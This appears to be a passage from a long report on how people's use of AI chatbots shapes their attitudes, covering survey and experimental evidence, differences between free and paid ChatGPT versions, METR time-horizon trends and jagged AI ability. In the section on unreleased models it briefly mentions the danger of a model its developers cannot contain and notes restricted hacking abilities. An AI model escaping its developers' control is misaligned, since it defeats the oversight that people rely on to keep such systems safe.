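Every participant already had a ChatGPT account. The polling company YouGov asked 34,211 people in April and May 2023 whether they had one, and drew the sample from the 5,350 who did. About two-thirds of the sample were men, and nearly four-fifths had a degree. The abstract of the journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), no longer described the sample as near-representative. Still, most participants were not enthusiasts. Only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it. Leaving out the frequent users gave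 much the same results.

This evidence all concerns an early chatbot. ChatGPT in July 2023 could help with a paragraph, but it could not work alone for an hour and put a shop online, as Daniel's tool did. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports the researchers' own view that fears about personal job loss may rise as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more. People who watch an agent finish a day's worth of their work may react differently from these participants.

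### From one chatbot to AI in general

Haslberger and colleagues found that a session with one product changed people's views of AI as a whole. Two other experiments from early 2023 suggest that the effects of hands-on experience are often narrower.

Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, ran their study in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. Some of their 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the others did not. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and more inclined to enjoy it, but also gave them a more critical and realistic idea of what it could do. People can become less afraid of something because they discover it is less clever than they thought.

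The researchers also asked about uses of AI unrelated to the conversation. People who had talked to the chatbot were less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete settings such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. Their hopes for what AI might do for society did not change.

That last result seems to conflict with the ten-point fall in the share of Haslberger's participants who saw a threat to humanity. Schmidt and colleagues' study may have been too small to detect a shift that large. If each group had about 110 people, a difference between them on a yes-or-no question would have a margin of error of around 13 points. The two studies also asked different questions after different activities. Schmidt and colleagues' positive findings, which also concern an early model, are therefore more informative than their negative ones.

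A larger experiment looked at people whom AI had apparently judged. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes how Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv followed more than 1,500 American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, through three rounds of surveys and paid tasks. In February 2023 the workers answered questions about whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who gets food stamps. They also learned about two possible follow-up jobs. One paid $1, and the other paid $3 and supposedly needed someone good at seeing the bigger picture.

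Three days later, each worker who took up the offer learned which job they had got. Half were told that a member of the hiring team had decided, and the other half that an algorithm had. In fact, both the jobs and the explanations were assigned at random, and the two jobs involved the same work. This let Margalit and Raviv compare welcome and unwelcome decisions, each attributed to either a person or an algorithm.

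The workers' task was to read eight comments by experts and rate how positive or negative they were. In a second experiment within the first, some workers read comments mostly about AI's benefits, some mostly about its dangers, and others about the future of fashion. Four to seven days later, they received a survey that seemed unrelated and appeared to come from a different employer. It repeated the questions about algorithms in government.

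Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to workers' views on what the government should do, whether it had given them the better job or the worse one. Nearly three-quarters of those in the algorithm group later remembered that an algorithm had assigned their job, and they were less satisfied with the assignment and put less effort into the work than people who thought a human had chosen.

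Reading eight short comments changed workers' opinions about AI. For example, workers who read about its benefits were 12 points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read about its dangers were eight points less likely. Initial sceptics became more favourable after reading about the benefits, so people weren't just accepting what they already believed. Opinions about using AI for parole and other decisions that punish individuals hardly changed.

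The workers received one decision from the algorithm but never used it, so this result does not show that reading about AI generally changes minds more than using it does. They had no chance to see what the algorithm could do, how often it erred or whether it improved when they rephrased a request, whereas the comments dealt directly with the kinds of decision that the survey asked about. Someone who has spent a month watching a chatbot misread housing-benefit forms has evidence about AI in the welfare system that these workers lacked. The experiment does show that a vivid personal encounter with AI can leave people's views on policy unchanged. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, which was new at the time, so most probably had little experience of chatbots to compare with this encounter.

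### Weeks and months of use

The newer trials last longer than half an hour, but they mostly compare different ways of using AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) examines the effects of adapting a chatbot to each person over several sessions. In every version it compares, participants came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, from one session to the next. This is some of the most direct evidence on beliefs about capability, which polls rarely cover. But because the rise happened in every version, random assignment cannot show what caused it. People may have learned what the chatbot was good at, or they may have grown fond of it and judged it more generously.

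An experiment run with OpenAI randomly assigned people to talk to an AI about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked, every day for a month. According to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the researchers had already found that a single conversation can shift whether people later prefer to talk to an AI or a human, even if they did not choose the AI the first time. They worried that this preference might only reflect the conversation people had just had, so they designed the month-long study. But wanting to talk to an AI again is different from believing that AI is capable or safe. Haslberger and colleagues told some people to use AI and others not to, then asked both groups about its risks, which neither of these trials did.

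Studies that track opinion without assigning anyone to use AI can cover much longer periods. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss study, is the clearest warning against expecting acceptance to grow with use. The researchers surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision, including granting a loan, choosing whom to interview for a job, diagnosing an illness and releasing a prisoner.

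Averaged across the seven, the share who found this "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans to decide without any AI involvement rose from 18% to 26%. ChatGPT was released during the same 17 months, and by the end of them 45% of the respondents had at least tried it.

The two surveys don't show that trying ChatGPT turned people against AI. They had different respondents, so they can't show whether any individual changed their mind. More than half of the second group had never tried ChatGPT, but nearly everyone had heard of it, and Swiss news coverage of AI was rising steeply at the time. Even if opinion among the 45% who had tried it had stayed at its 2022 level, a rise to 35% among everyone else would have brought the overall figure to 30%.

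Acceptance changed much more in some groups than in others. It stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees but fell among those with less education, and it fell more widely among women than among men. Baumann and colleagues also asked about decisions that a loan officer or a doctor makes about someone else's life. A person might well enjoy using ChatGPT to plan a holiday and, for that reason, not want it to make parole decisions.

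Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students at the University of California, San Diego, about their trust in GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. They surveyed the same students three times: before an 80-minute class on Copilot, at the end of the class, and after a ten-day project. About half the students had never used Copilot before the class. The instructor explained how such tools work, showed Copilot getting things both right and wrong, and gave the students a small task to do with it. For the project, each student used Copilot to add a feature to an existing program of about 23,500 lines.

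| Change in trust that students reported | After the class | After the ten-day project |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| Stayed the same | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| Decreased | 16.9% | 36.6% |

The students' trust in Copilot diverged after longer use. More than twice as many reported losing trust after the project as after the class, and 40% of those whose trust had grown in the class then reported that it fell. Yet their average trust scores did not fall, since an average can rise slightly even when more than a third of people move in the other direction. On a five-point scale, agreement that Copilot's output is as good as a highly competent person's rose from 2.86 after the class to 3.14 after the project.

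The students reported different experiences with Copilot even though they had all worked on the same feature in the same program. Of those whose trust rose, 57% mentioned that Copilot had written correct code. Of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned that it had written incorrect code, and the same share said that it needed a competent programmer to do some of the work. One student had to find the right file without Copilot's help because Copilot could not locate it, even with the whole program available. Some of this variation may be due to luck or to how students phrased their requests.

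Shah and colleagues had no group that did the project without Copilot, and the class taught students about the tool as well as letting them try it, so it is hard to separate the effect of using Copilot from the effect of the teaching. But the study is evidence that people's opinion of an AI tool can change after their first reaction to it.

Longer use may also weaken people's feelings about AI, both positive and negative. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) compares answers that the same 114 people gave more than a year apart. They reported becoming more dependent on AI, but both their positive and their negative attitudes to it had weakened. Google's question would miss this change, because someone whose excitement and concern had both faded could give the same answer in both years. The finding is tentative because the sample was small and there was no comparison group, but it plausibly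 describes how a novelty becomes routine.

A much larger panel could eventually help to fill the gap left by the polls. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, surveyed Americans every two months from September 2024 to July 2025 for a study called "Evolution of AI perceptions". The study covers trust, views of AI's opportunities and risks, and beliefs about what AI systems can do. The institute's *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* still listed several of the analyses as in progress in January 2026.

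Selection can still bias a study of this kind if some participants are more likely to drop out than others. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports that 1,007 people took part in the first round and 514 in the sixth, while the share who used AI rose from 76% to 89%. Part of that rise probably comes from people taking up AI, but dropout alone could explain all of it. The figures would look the same if nobody had started or stopped using AI, and 60% of the users but only 23% of the non-users had stayed to the end. Trust could also appear to rise if people who distrust AI get bored with answering questions about it and drop out.

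The study also leaves out people who reject AI altogether. According to IWM's *AI Trends_Wave6*, the questionnaire ends immediately for anyone who doesn't use AI and isn't open to using it in the coming months. That makes sense for research on how users' views develop, but researchers can't use the panel to explain the views of people who refuse to try AI.

### Why the experiments can't be subtracted from the survey gap

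For several reasons, subtracting the British experiment's result from the 57-point gap in Google's survey doesn't show how much of the gap is due to selection. If using ChatGPT makes people eight or ten points more favourable, the subtraction would attribute about a sixth of the gap to use and the rest to selection.

The two studies used different questions. Google's published figures class everyone as either "concerned" or "excited", so a slight change of feeling can move a person from one group to the other. In the experiment, people rated their agreement on a five-point scale with a neutral middle, so a slight change might only move them from disagreeing to being unsure, which would not count. The same shift in feeling could therefore produce a larger number in Google's survey than in the experiment.

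The amount of use differs even more. The survey compares people who use AI a lot, many of whom have probably done so for months or years, with people who don't use it at all. The experiment compares people who had just used ChatGPT for half an hour with people who had not used it in that time. Both groups had accounts, and most of them had used it before. There is no reason to expect each further session to add another ten points, which would more than cover the whole gap after six sessions. A second session may teach people less than the first, the effect of the first may have worn off by then, and the Copilot students show that further use can reduce trust.

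A beginner's reaction could be stronger or weaker than an account holder's. Haslberger and colleagues think their estimates are probably low, because many participants had already got over the surprise of first seeing ChatGPT work. But people who opened an account in the first half of 2023 were presumably more curious about AI than those who didn't, and someone who has decided to avoid it might come to the same tasks looking for faults. The survey is also from late 2025 and covers 21 countries, while the experiment took place in one country with tools more than two years older.

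The evidence supports the view that using AI changes people's attitudes to it and that their attitudes affect whether they use it. Random assignment gives good reason to think that using an early ChatGPT made British account holders more favourable to AI, at least for a few minutes. Many Americans who don't use chatbots say they have no interest in them, so attitudes also affect who starts. Use and attitudes can also reinforce each other. An optimist who has a good first session may use AI more and become more optimistic, while a pessimist who tries it once and gets a bad answer may not go back.

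Researchers could run a better test by recruiting adults who have never used AI, giving a random half of them access and a reason to use it for several months, and asking everyone Google's question before and after. Even this test would miss people who refused to take part. In the imaginary town, they are among the 40 pessimists who never tried the chatbot, and the experiments so far provide very little evidence about how such people would react if they tried it.

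## How free, older and limited versions shape judgement

Haslberger and colleagues knew when their participants used ChatGPT and what they used it for. A pollster who only asks people whether they have used ChatGPT doesn't learn either of these things, and two people who both say yes may have used models released two years apart. More than nine in ten ChatGPT users don't pay for it, which means many opinions about AI are based on its weaker versions. Experience with a free chatbot is good evidence of what AI currently does for most of the people who use it, though it is poor evidence of the most that AI can do.

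### What "I used ChatGPT" leaves out

A user's plan only partly determines which model answers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* listed GPT-6 Astra for Plus subscribers in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT meant for long tasks and programming. Using Astra in ordinary chat required a Pro, Business or Enterprise plan, so Plus subscribers who used only chat did not use Astra, even though their plan included it. Rojas reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) that Plus and Pro subscribers got GPT-6.2 in Work and Codex when OpenAI released it on 17 November.

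Even the model's name may not identify which system someone used. In August 2026, OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation but left the version in Work and Codex unchanged, according to its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). After that, two people who had both used GPT-5.6 Sol could have used different systems.

Versions also differ in how long they reason. Many recent models can work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, which is slower but helps with hard questions. The August update gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider to set how much of this ChatGPT does, and gave free users a "Think" button. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, the button was inside a menu in the phone app and was still being added to the website. Free users who never open that menu are judging ChatGPT by its quick answers.

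In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of people using a reasoning model on a given day had recently risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Those shares have probably grown since, but for most of the time people were forming their opinions of ChatGPT, hardly any free users had used one of its reasoning models.

Sometimes the software chooses the model. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that same month, had an automatic switch that sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model. Altman said the switch had broken for part of a day just after the launch, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". People who tried it that day could not have known this. Voice conversations had a similar hidden change. Until September 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers who used up their daily allowance continued with a smaller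 voice model, according to OpenAI's release notes.

Free ChatGPT users can send as many text messages as they like, but they face separate limits on file uploads, data analysis, image generation and voice chats. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* reports that they also get some access to Codex, Work and deep research (a mode that searches many sources and writes a report), but less than subscribers. When a conversation reaches its length limit, ChatGPT may offer to continue in a new chat from a summary, and OpenAI warns that the summary can leave out an earlier instruction. A man drafting a long letter to his landlord might then see ChatGPT drop the polite tone he had asked for and conclude that AI can't follow instructions.

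Where people live can shape their view of AI tools as much as what they pay. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run on Astra, have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area could not get them at launch. A Londoner and a New Yorker on the same $200 plan could therefore have quite different ideas of what ChatGPT does.

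Most users have none of this. In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users, Search Engine Land reports. If everyone who paid was also a weekly user, about 6.6% of weekly users paid. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* gives a similar estimate. These figures probably overstate how many people had a better model in chat. The consumer subscribers may include people on Go, which costs about $5 a month in India and has had the same chat model as the free plan since August.

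### A voice two years behind

Ruth's question about the car wash shows how an old version can mislead someone who hasn't been careless. Nothing in the conversation indicated that the voice mode ran on an old model. Willison used the knowledge cutoff the model gave to date it to the period of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. A model's statement about itself is imperfect evidence, but almost any user could have made the same check by asking for the cutoff.

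The date matters most for her belief that progress has stalled, because a model from 2024 can't provide evidence of what happened in 2025. The model's age doesn't explain the failure itself, though, since most of the text models that Wunderlich tested in February 2026 failed the same question.

The system behind the voice button has changed several times since then. OpenAI replaced the old model in July. From September, voice mode could use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions, and the choice of models depended on the user's plan. OpenAI's listed limits for September gave Go subscribers up to three hours a day with a small voice model and Plus subscribers three hours with the full one, while a $200 plan had no limit. In October OpenAI introduced another pair of voice models. If Ruth asks again in December, she will be testing a different system, and which one will depend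 partly on her plan.

### Karpathy's argument and an earlier version of it

People have made this complaint since ChatGPT was a year old. Willison (2023) quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who asked for a show of hands at his talks and found that almost everyone had used the free version of ChatGPT and almost no one had used GPT-4, then only for subscribers. Mollick increasingly thought that by giving away the "bad" AI, OpenAI was causing people to miss why a minority found AI so important. A show of hands is a crude survey, but people who attend such talks are presumably more interested in AI than most, so the public's use of GPT-4 was probably even lower.

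The first part of Andrej Karpathy's April 2026 argument is close to Mollick's. He thought many people had tried free ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it influence their views too much. They laughed at its quirks and hallucinations, and at clips of the voice mode getting easy questions wrong. But those models could not show what the newest agents, especially Codex and Claude Code, could do.

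Karpathy's second argument was that the recent gains were concentrated in highly technical work, while typical uses, such as searches, writing and advice, had improved much less noticeably. Even someone paying $200 a month for the best available model would see little of the progress that had astonished programmers if they used it to plan dinners.

He gave two reasons for this, which Willison also quotes. The first is that reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and earns a reward for the successful ones, works best where software can judge success. A computer can check in seconds whether a program passes its tests, but it can't so easily check whether a letter of condolence is any good. The second is that businesses pay a lot for technical work, so AI companies put most of their people on making models better at it.

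Karpathy was responding to a post claiming that people's awe at AI depends entirely on how much they use it to code. He said that technical professionals with the newest agents watch a model finish work that would normally take days or weeks, so they take its abilities, rate of improvement and uses in hacking much more seriously. He joked that they were the most prone to "AI psychosis". People usually use his argument to criticise sceptics, but it also gives enthusiasts a reason for caution, because if progress is concentrated in their own field, they have been watching AI where it improves fastest.

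Some independent evidence supports the second part. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster around when reasoning models appeared in 2024. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has also tried models on tasks that require judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

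Ordinary advice has also improved, however, including for people who don't pay. OpenAI tested its August models on financial, medical and legal questions that needed factual detail. Answers containing an error were 62% less common with the free model and 68% less common with the paid model than with the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant. Nearly all the improvement came from using a newer model, which suggests that for everyday questions the date of someone's experience matters more than their tier. OpenAI ran this test itself and didn't report how often the older model went wrong, so the remaining errors could be rare or common.

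### How fast an impression ages

For software work, METR's time horizon gives a rough way to calculate how out of date an impression is. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *m*/3.6 over *m* months, so a year-old impression predates a roughly tenfold rise.

The table compares this with a doubling time of seven months, which is close to the average for 2019 to 2025.

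| Age of the impression | Rise since then, doubling every 3.6 months | Rise since then, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 months (Ruth's and Daniel's) | 6.9 times | 2.7 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both, allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time were 10% longer or shorter, the one-year rise would be between about eightfold and thirteenfold.

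Comparing individual models gives a figure lower than tenfold. When Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made her forecasts for 2026 in January, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. A year after that release, the best public models had reached 27 hours, between five and six times as long. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because METR had moved to a new, harder set of tasks in the meantime, but "tenfold" is best read as the slope of a trend rather than the difference between two particular models.

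Even an expert's view can quickly seem out of date. In January, Cotra's middle estimate was that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Just seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative because the next Claude model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours was quite close to her January forecast, which may therefore have been more accurate than her correction.

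A tenfold rise in the time horizon doesn't mean AI has become ten times better, even at software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

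We have even less reason to apply the figure to other kinds of work. METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, and most have answers that software can check. Karpathy's technical reason implies that AI should improve fastest on exactly these tasks. A teacher who tried marking essays with AI a year ago should assume that her impression is out of date, but she can't conclude that AI now marks essays ten times as well, or that it can mark ten times as many before making a mistake.

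Even within AI research, ordinary work is harder for AI than test tasks of the same length. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI staff delegate research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents complete 46% of them. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven. A system with a 27-hour horizon would do much better on METR's tasks of that length.

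Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, emphasizes this difference most. He looked at the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, which was 133 times the estimate from internal work at OpenAI and 177 times the estimate from internal work at Google. Those ratios imply that the agents could reliably complete real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

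Part of that gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. He also lists objections to his own argument, including that some of the tasks staff delegate may be impossible. But even a tenfold gap would matter to anyone who uses the METR trend to tell a colleague how much their work will soon change. The trend is good evidence that last year's opinion of AI coding is out of date, but much weaker evidence of what the new opinion should be.

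### Old models in new publications

Published studies age in the same way, and a recent publication date can hide it. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a test of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The broadcasters had collected the answers from free versions in May and June. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August, before the results appeared.

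The study was well designed to describe the answers people were getting in mid-2025, and it used the versions that most readers had. Anyone who quotes the 45% in December 2026 as the error rate of "AI" assumes that models a year and a half newer make the same mistakes, and that free and paid versions perform alike. Either assumption could be nearly true for news, where much depends on which pages the assistant finds, but the study can't show that because its authors tested neither newer models nor paid ones.

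Medical reviews add another delay because they combine studies that were already somewhat out of date. In a review published in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025, Hirotaka Takita and colleagues pooled 83 studies of how well generative AI diagnoses illness. On average, the models were right 52% of the time, about as often as doctors in general but significantly less often than experts. The review covered research up to June 2024, and the models it included most often were GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-3.5, from 2022. A patient who finds the review at the end of 2026 will be reading a paper less than two years old, but most of the systems it covers will be more than three years old.

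Researchers can't avoid this altogether, because careful testing and peer review take months and new models arrive every few weeks. But they can report the exact version, settings and test dates, and keep their questions so that others can rerun them. Readers can quote the test date instead of the publication date. Some findings also last longer than others. An experiment on how people react when a chatbot is confidently wrong may stay useful for years after the chatbot is gone, but a percentage of correct diagnoses applies only to the model tested.

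### What the laboratories keep back

Paying for the top plan gives people better models than the free version does, but not the most capable ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The sources are anonymous, but some of the models' results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical proofs.

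An unreleased model isn't always much more capable than released ones, though. In August, Anthropic said that an unreleased model it called "Model 2" was noticeably better at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used it heavily for coding and other agent work. But the improvement was smaller than that between two of the company's earlier models that year, and Anthropic said it routinely trains experimental models it never means to release.

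Companies can also release a model but withhold some of its abilities. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that only trusted testers would have access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities at first, as Axios reports in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A subscriber who asked Astra to break into a test network and got a refusal would have learned about OpenAI's restrictions but not whether Astra could do it.

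Outsiders have no good way to measure how far ahead the internal systems are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually deep access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but the public can't check much of the evidence behind them.

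This matters most for beliefs about risk. Some of the dangers that worry employees, such as a model that its developers can't contain, would appear first inside a company, in a system that no customer has tried. Neither Ruth's free account nor Daniel's subscription provides direct evidence about such a system.

### When "you used the wrong model" is a fair reply

The free version is the right one to test for questions about AI's present effects on most people. A health charity that wants to know what a billion weekly users are told when they ask ChatGPT about chest pain should test the default model at its default setting, using it as an anxious person would. Testing Astra with the reasoning turned up would give more flattering results, but few of those people use that product. The BBC and its partners had good reason to choose free versions for the same purpose.

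Which version to judge by depends on the question. An accountant wondering whether AI could take over her work next year needs to see the best agent available, with access to her software, because next year's ordinary product may resemble it. A school deciding whether to let pupils use a chatbot for homework needs to look at the version its pupils have. An enthusiast who watches an agent do accounts on a $500 plan, then tells a friend that "ChatGPT can do your accounts", makes Ruth's mistake in the opposite direction.

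A more serious complaint from sceptics is that the reply keeps changing which version people should judge AI by. In December 2023 Mollick's advice implied that it should be GPT-4. By April 2026 the reply was that nobody should judge AI by a model from the GPT-4o period. Each statement may have been correct when its author made it. But if people blame every failure on the wrong version, no failure can count against the claim that AI is highly capable.

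OpenAI gave this kind of reply when it launched GPT-6.2. Early testers complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before tasks were complete and gave confusing answers, despite impressive benchmark results. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that it could still make the models better to use. OpenAI may be right about the reviewers, and they can easily check by giving the released models the same tasks and seeing whether the loops have gone.

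The reply becomes testable when the person making it says, before the next attempt, which version, settings and tools should succeed, on which task, and how often. They also need to say what they will conclude if it fails. Suppose Daniel tells Ruth that a particular paid model, with reasoning turned up, will answer her car-wash question correctly at least nine times in ten. They ask it five times, in a new chat each time, and it gets three wrong. If Daniel were right, a result that bad would happen less than 1% of the time. He should then accept that this model can't reliably answer the question, instead of recommending a more expensive one.

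Ruth also has to commit to giving up the claim that AI in general can't answer such questions if the paid model gets all five right. She can still say that the voice mode failed and that millions of people were using it. If the old version still exists, they should run it alongside the new one so they can tell whether the model made the difference or Daniel just worded the question better.

People outside the company can't run this test on an unreleased model, so they can't check an employee's claim that it would have succeeded. The claim deserves little weight unless the company lets outsiders try the model or publishes work they can check. A mathematical proof is one of the few kinds of work that qualify, because people can verify it without access to the model that wrote it.

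## Generalising from one task to another when ability is uneven

People can try an AI tool on only a few tasks and have to guess how it would do on the rest. Such guesses work fairly well with other people because human skills tend to come in familiar combinations. For example, someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. AI skills combine differently, but in experiments with models from 2023, people predicted what AI could do from what humans find easy or hard, even where human difficulty didn't predict AI performance.

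### Jagged ability

When maths questions are ranked by how many people get them wrong, a typical student answers most of the easy ones correctly and fails most of the hard ones. A system with jagged ability doesn't follow that ranking. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found an extreme case when they gave 414 school maths questions to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. It got just over 82% right and failed roughly a fifth of the questions at every level of human difficulty.

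Uneven ability does not always mislead people. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people use one without hesitation. They know where its ability ends. A chatbot will attempt almost anything in the same fluent style, so its users get much less warning that a task is beyond it.

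The term comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, who wrote of a "jagged technological frontier" between what AI could and couldn't do. The journal Organization Science published the study in March 2026, and Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes it. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write requests for it.

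One assignment was to develop and market a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of its subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other was a brand-strategy case that required combining a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and only 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the overview. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to accept its wrong answer. The overview may have made people more confident in the tool without helping them see where it would fail.

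GPT-4 is more than three years old, and a current model might not miss the same clue. The researchers also created both assignments, so the results don't show how much of a consultant's ordinary work GPT-4 would have made worse. But both assignments were realistic consulting work, and experienced professionals had no sign from the second one that GPT-4 would do badly on it.

AI ability was still uneven in late 2026. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but METR's staff found no use for the new tests of AI that models designed for them. The two results may come from different models, but the contrast fits Karpathy's view that progress has been fastest in technical work with checkable answers.

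### From a belief to a decision

A user who can't see where a model's ability ends has to infer it from the answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe mathematically how this inference affects what people get from AI.

A person's belief that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly is a number from 0 to 1, written *b*(*x*|*f*). After seeing the model's answer to a different question, *x′*, the person may revise that belief to *b*(*x*|*x′*, *f*). The human generalisation function is the rule people use to make this revision. For example, a shop owner might think there is a 70% chance that a chatbot can summarise her meetings properly. She sees it write a good reply to a customer and raises her estimate to 85%. If she hands over any job that she thinks it has at least an 80% chance of doing well,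 she will now use it to summarise her meetings.

An ordinary benchmark does not account for people's decisions about which questions to give a model. It scores the model *f* on a fixed set of questions as ∑ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)), where *p*(*x*) is the weight on question *x* and *t* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Vafa and colleagues replace the fixed weights with *h*(*x*|*f*), the share that question *x* makes up of the questions people choose to give that model. Performance in use is then ∑ *h*(*x*|*f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)). A model can score better by answering more questions correctly, or by making it easier for people to tell which questions it can answer.

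In their own example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, which deals with functions of several variables, but can't do the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user correctly works out that the first model is only good for arithmetic. After seeing the second handle some advanced problems, the user wrongly concludes that it can do all mathematics. The table shows what happens if the user has 100 questions of each kind.

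| Questions | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 asked, 100 right | 100 asked, 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | None asked | 100 asked, 0 right |
| Multivariable calculus | None asked | 100 asked, 100 right |
| Share of answers that are right | 100% | 67% |

The second model is at least as good on every question, yet a third of the answers it gives this user are wrong. It also gives 100 more right answers, so it is the better tool if the user can spot and discard the wrong ones without effort. If each wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, the user would have been better off with the weaker model.

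Vafa and colleagues prove that for any model that correctly answers every question that a weaker model does, there is still some way of choosing questions that makes the weaker model do better in use, provided neither model is always right or always wrong. The proof doesn't show that people choose questions that way, so the researchers also collected data on how people generalise.

### Which answers change people's minds

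The researchers recruited people online and asked each about 15 pairs of questions. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to another question and could change their estimate. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI benchmarks and covered subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. The dataset has 18,972 of these judgements.

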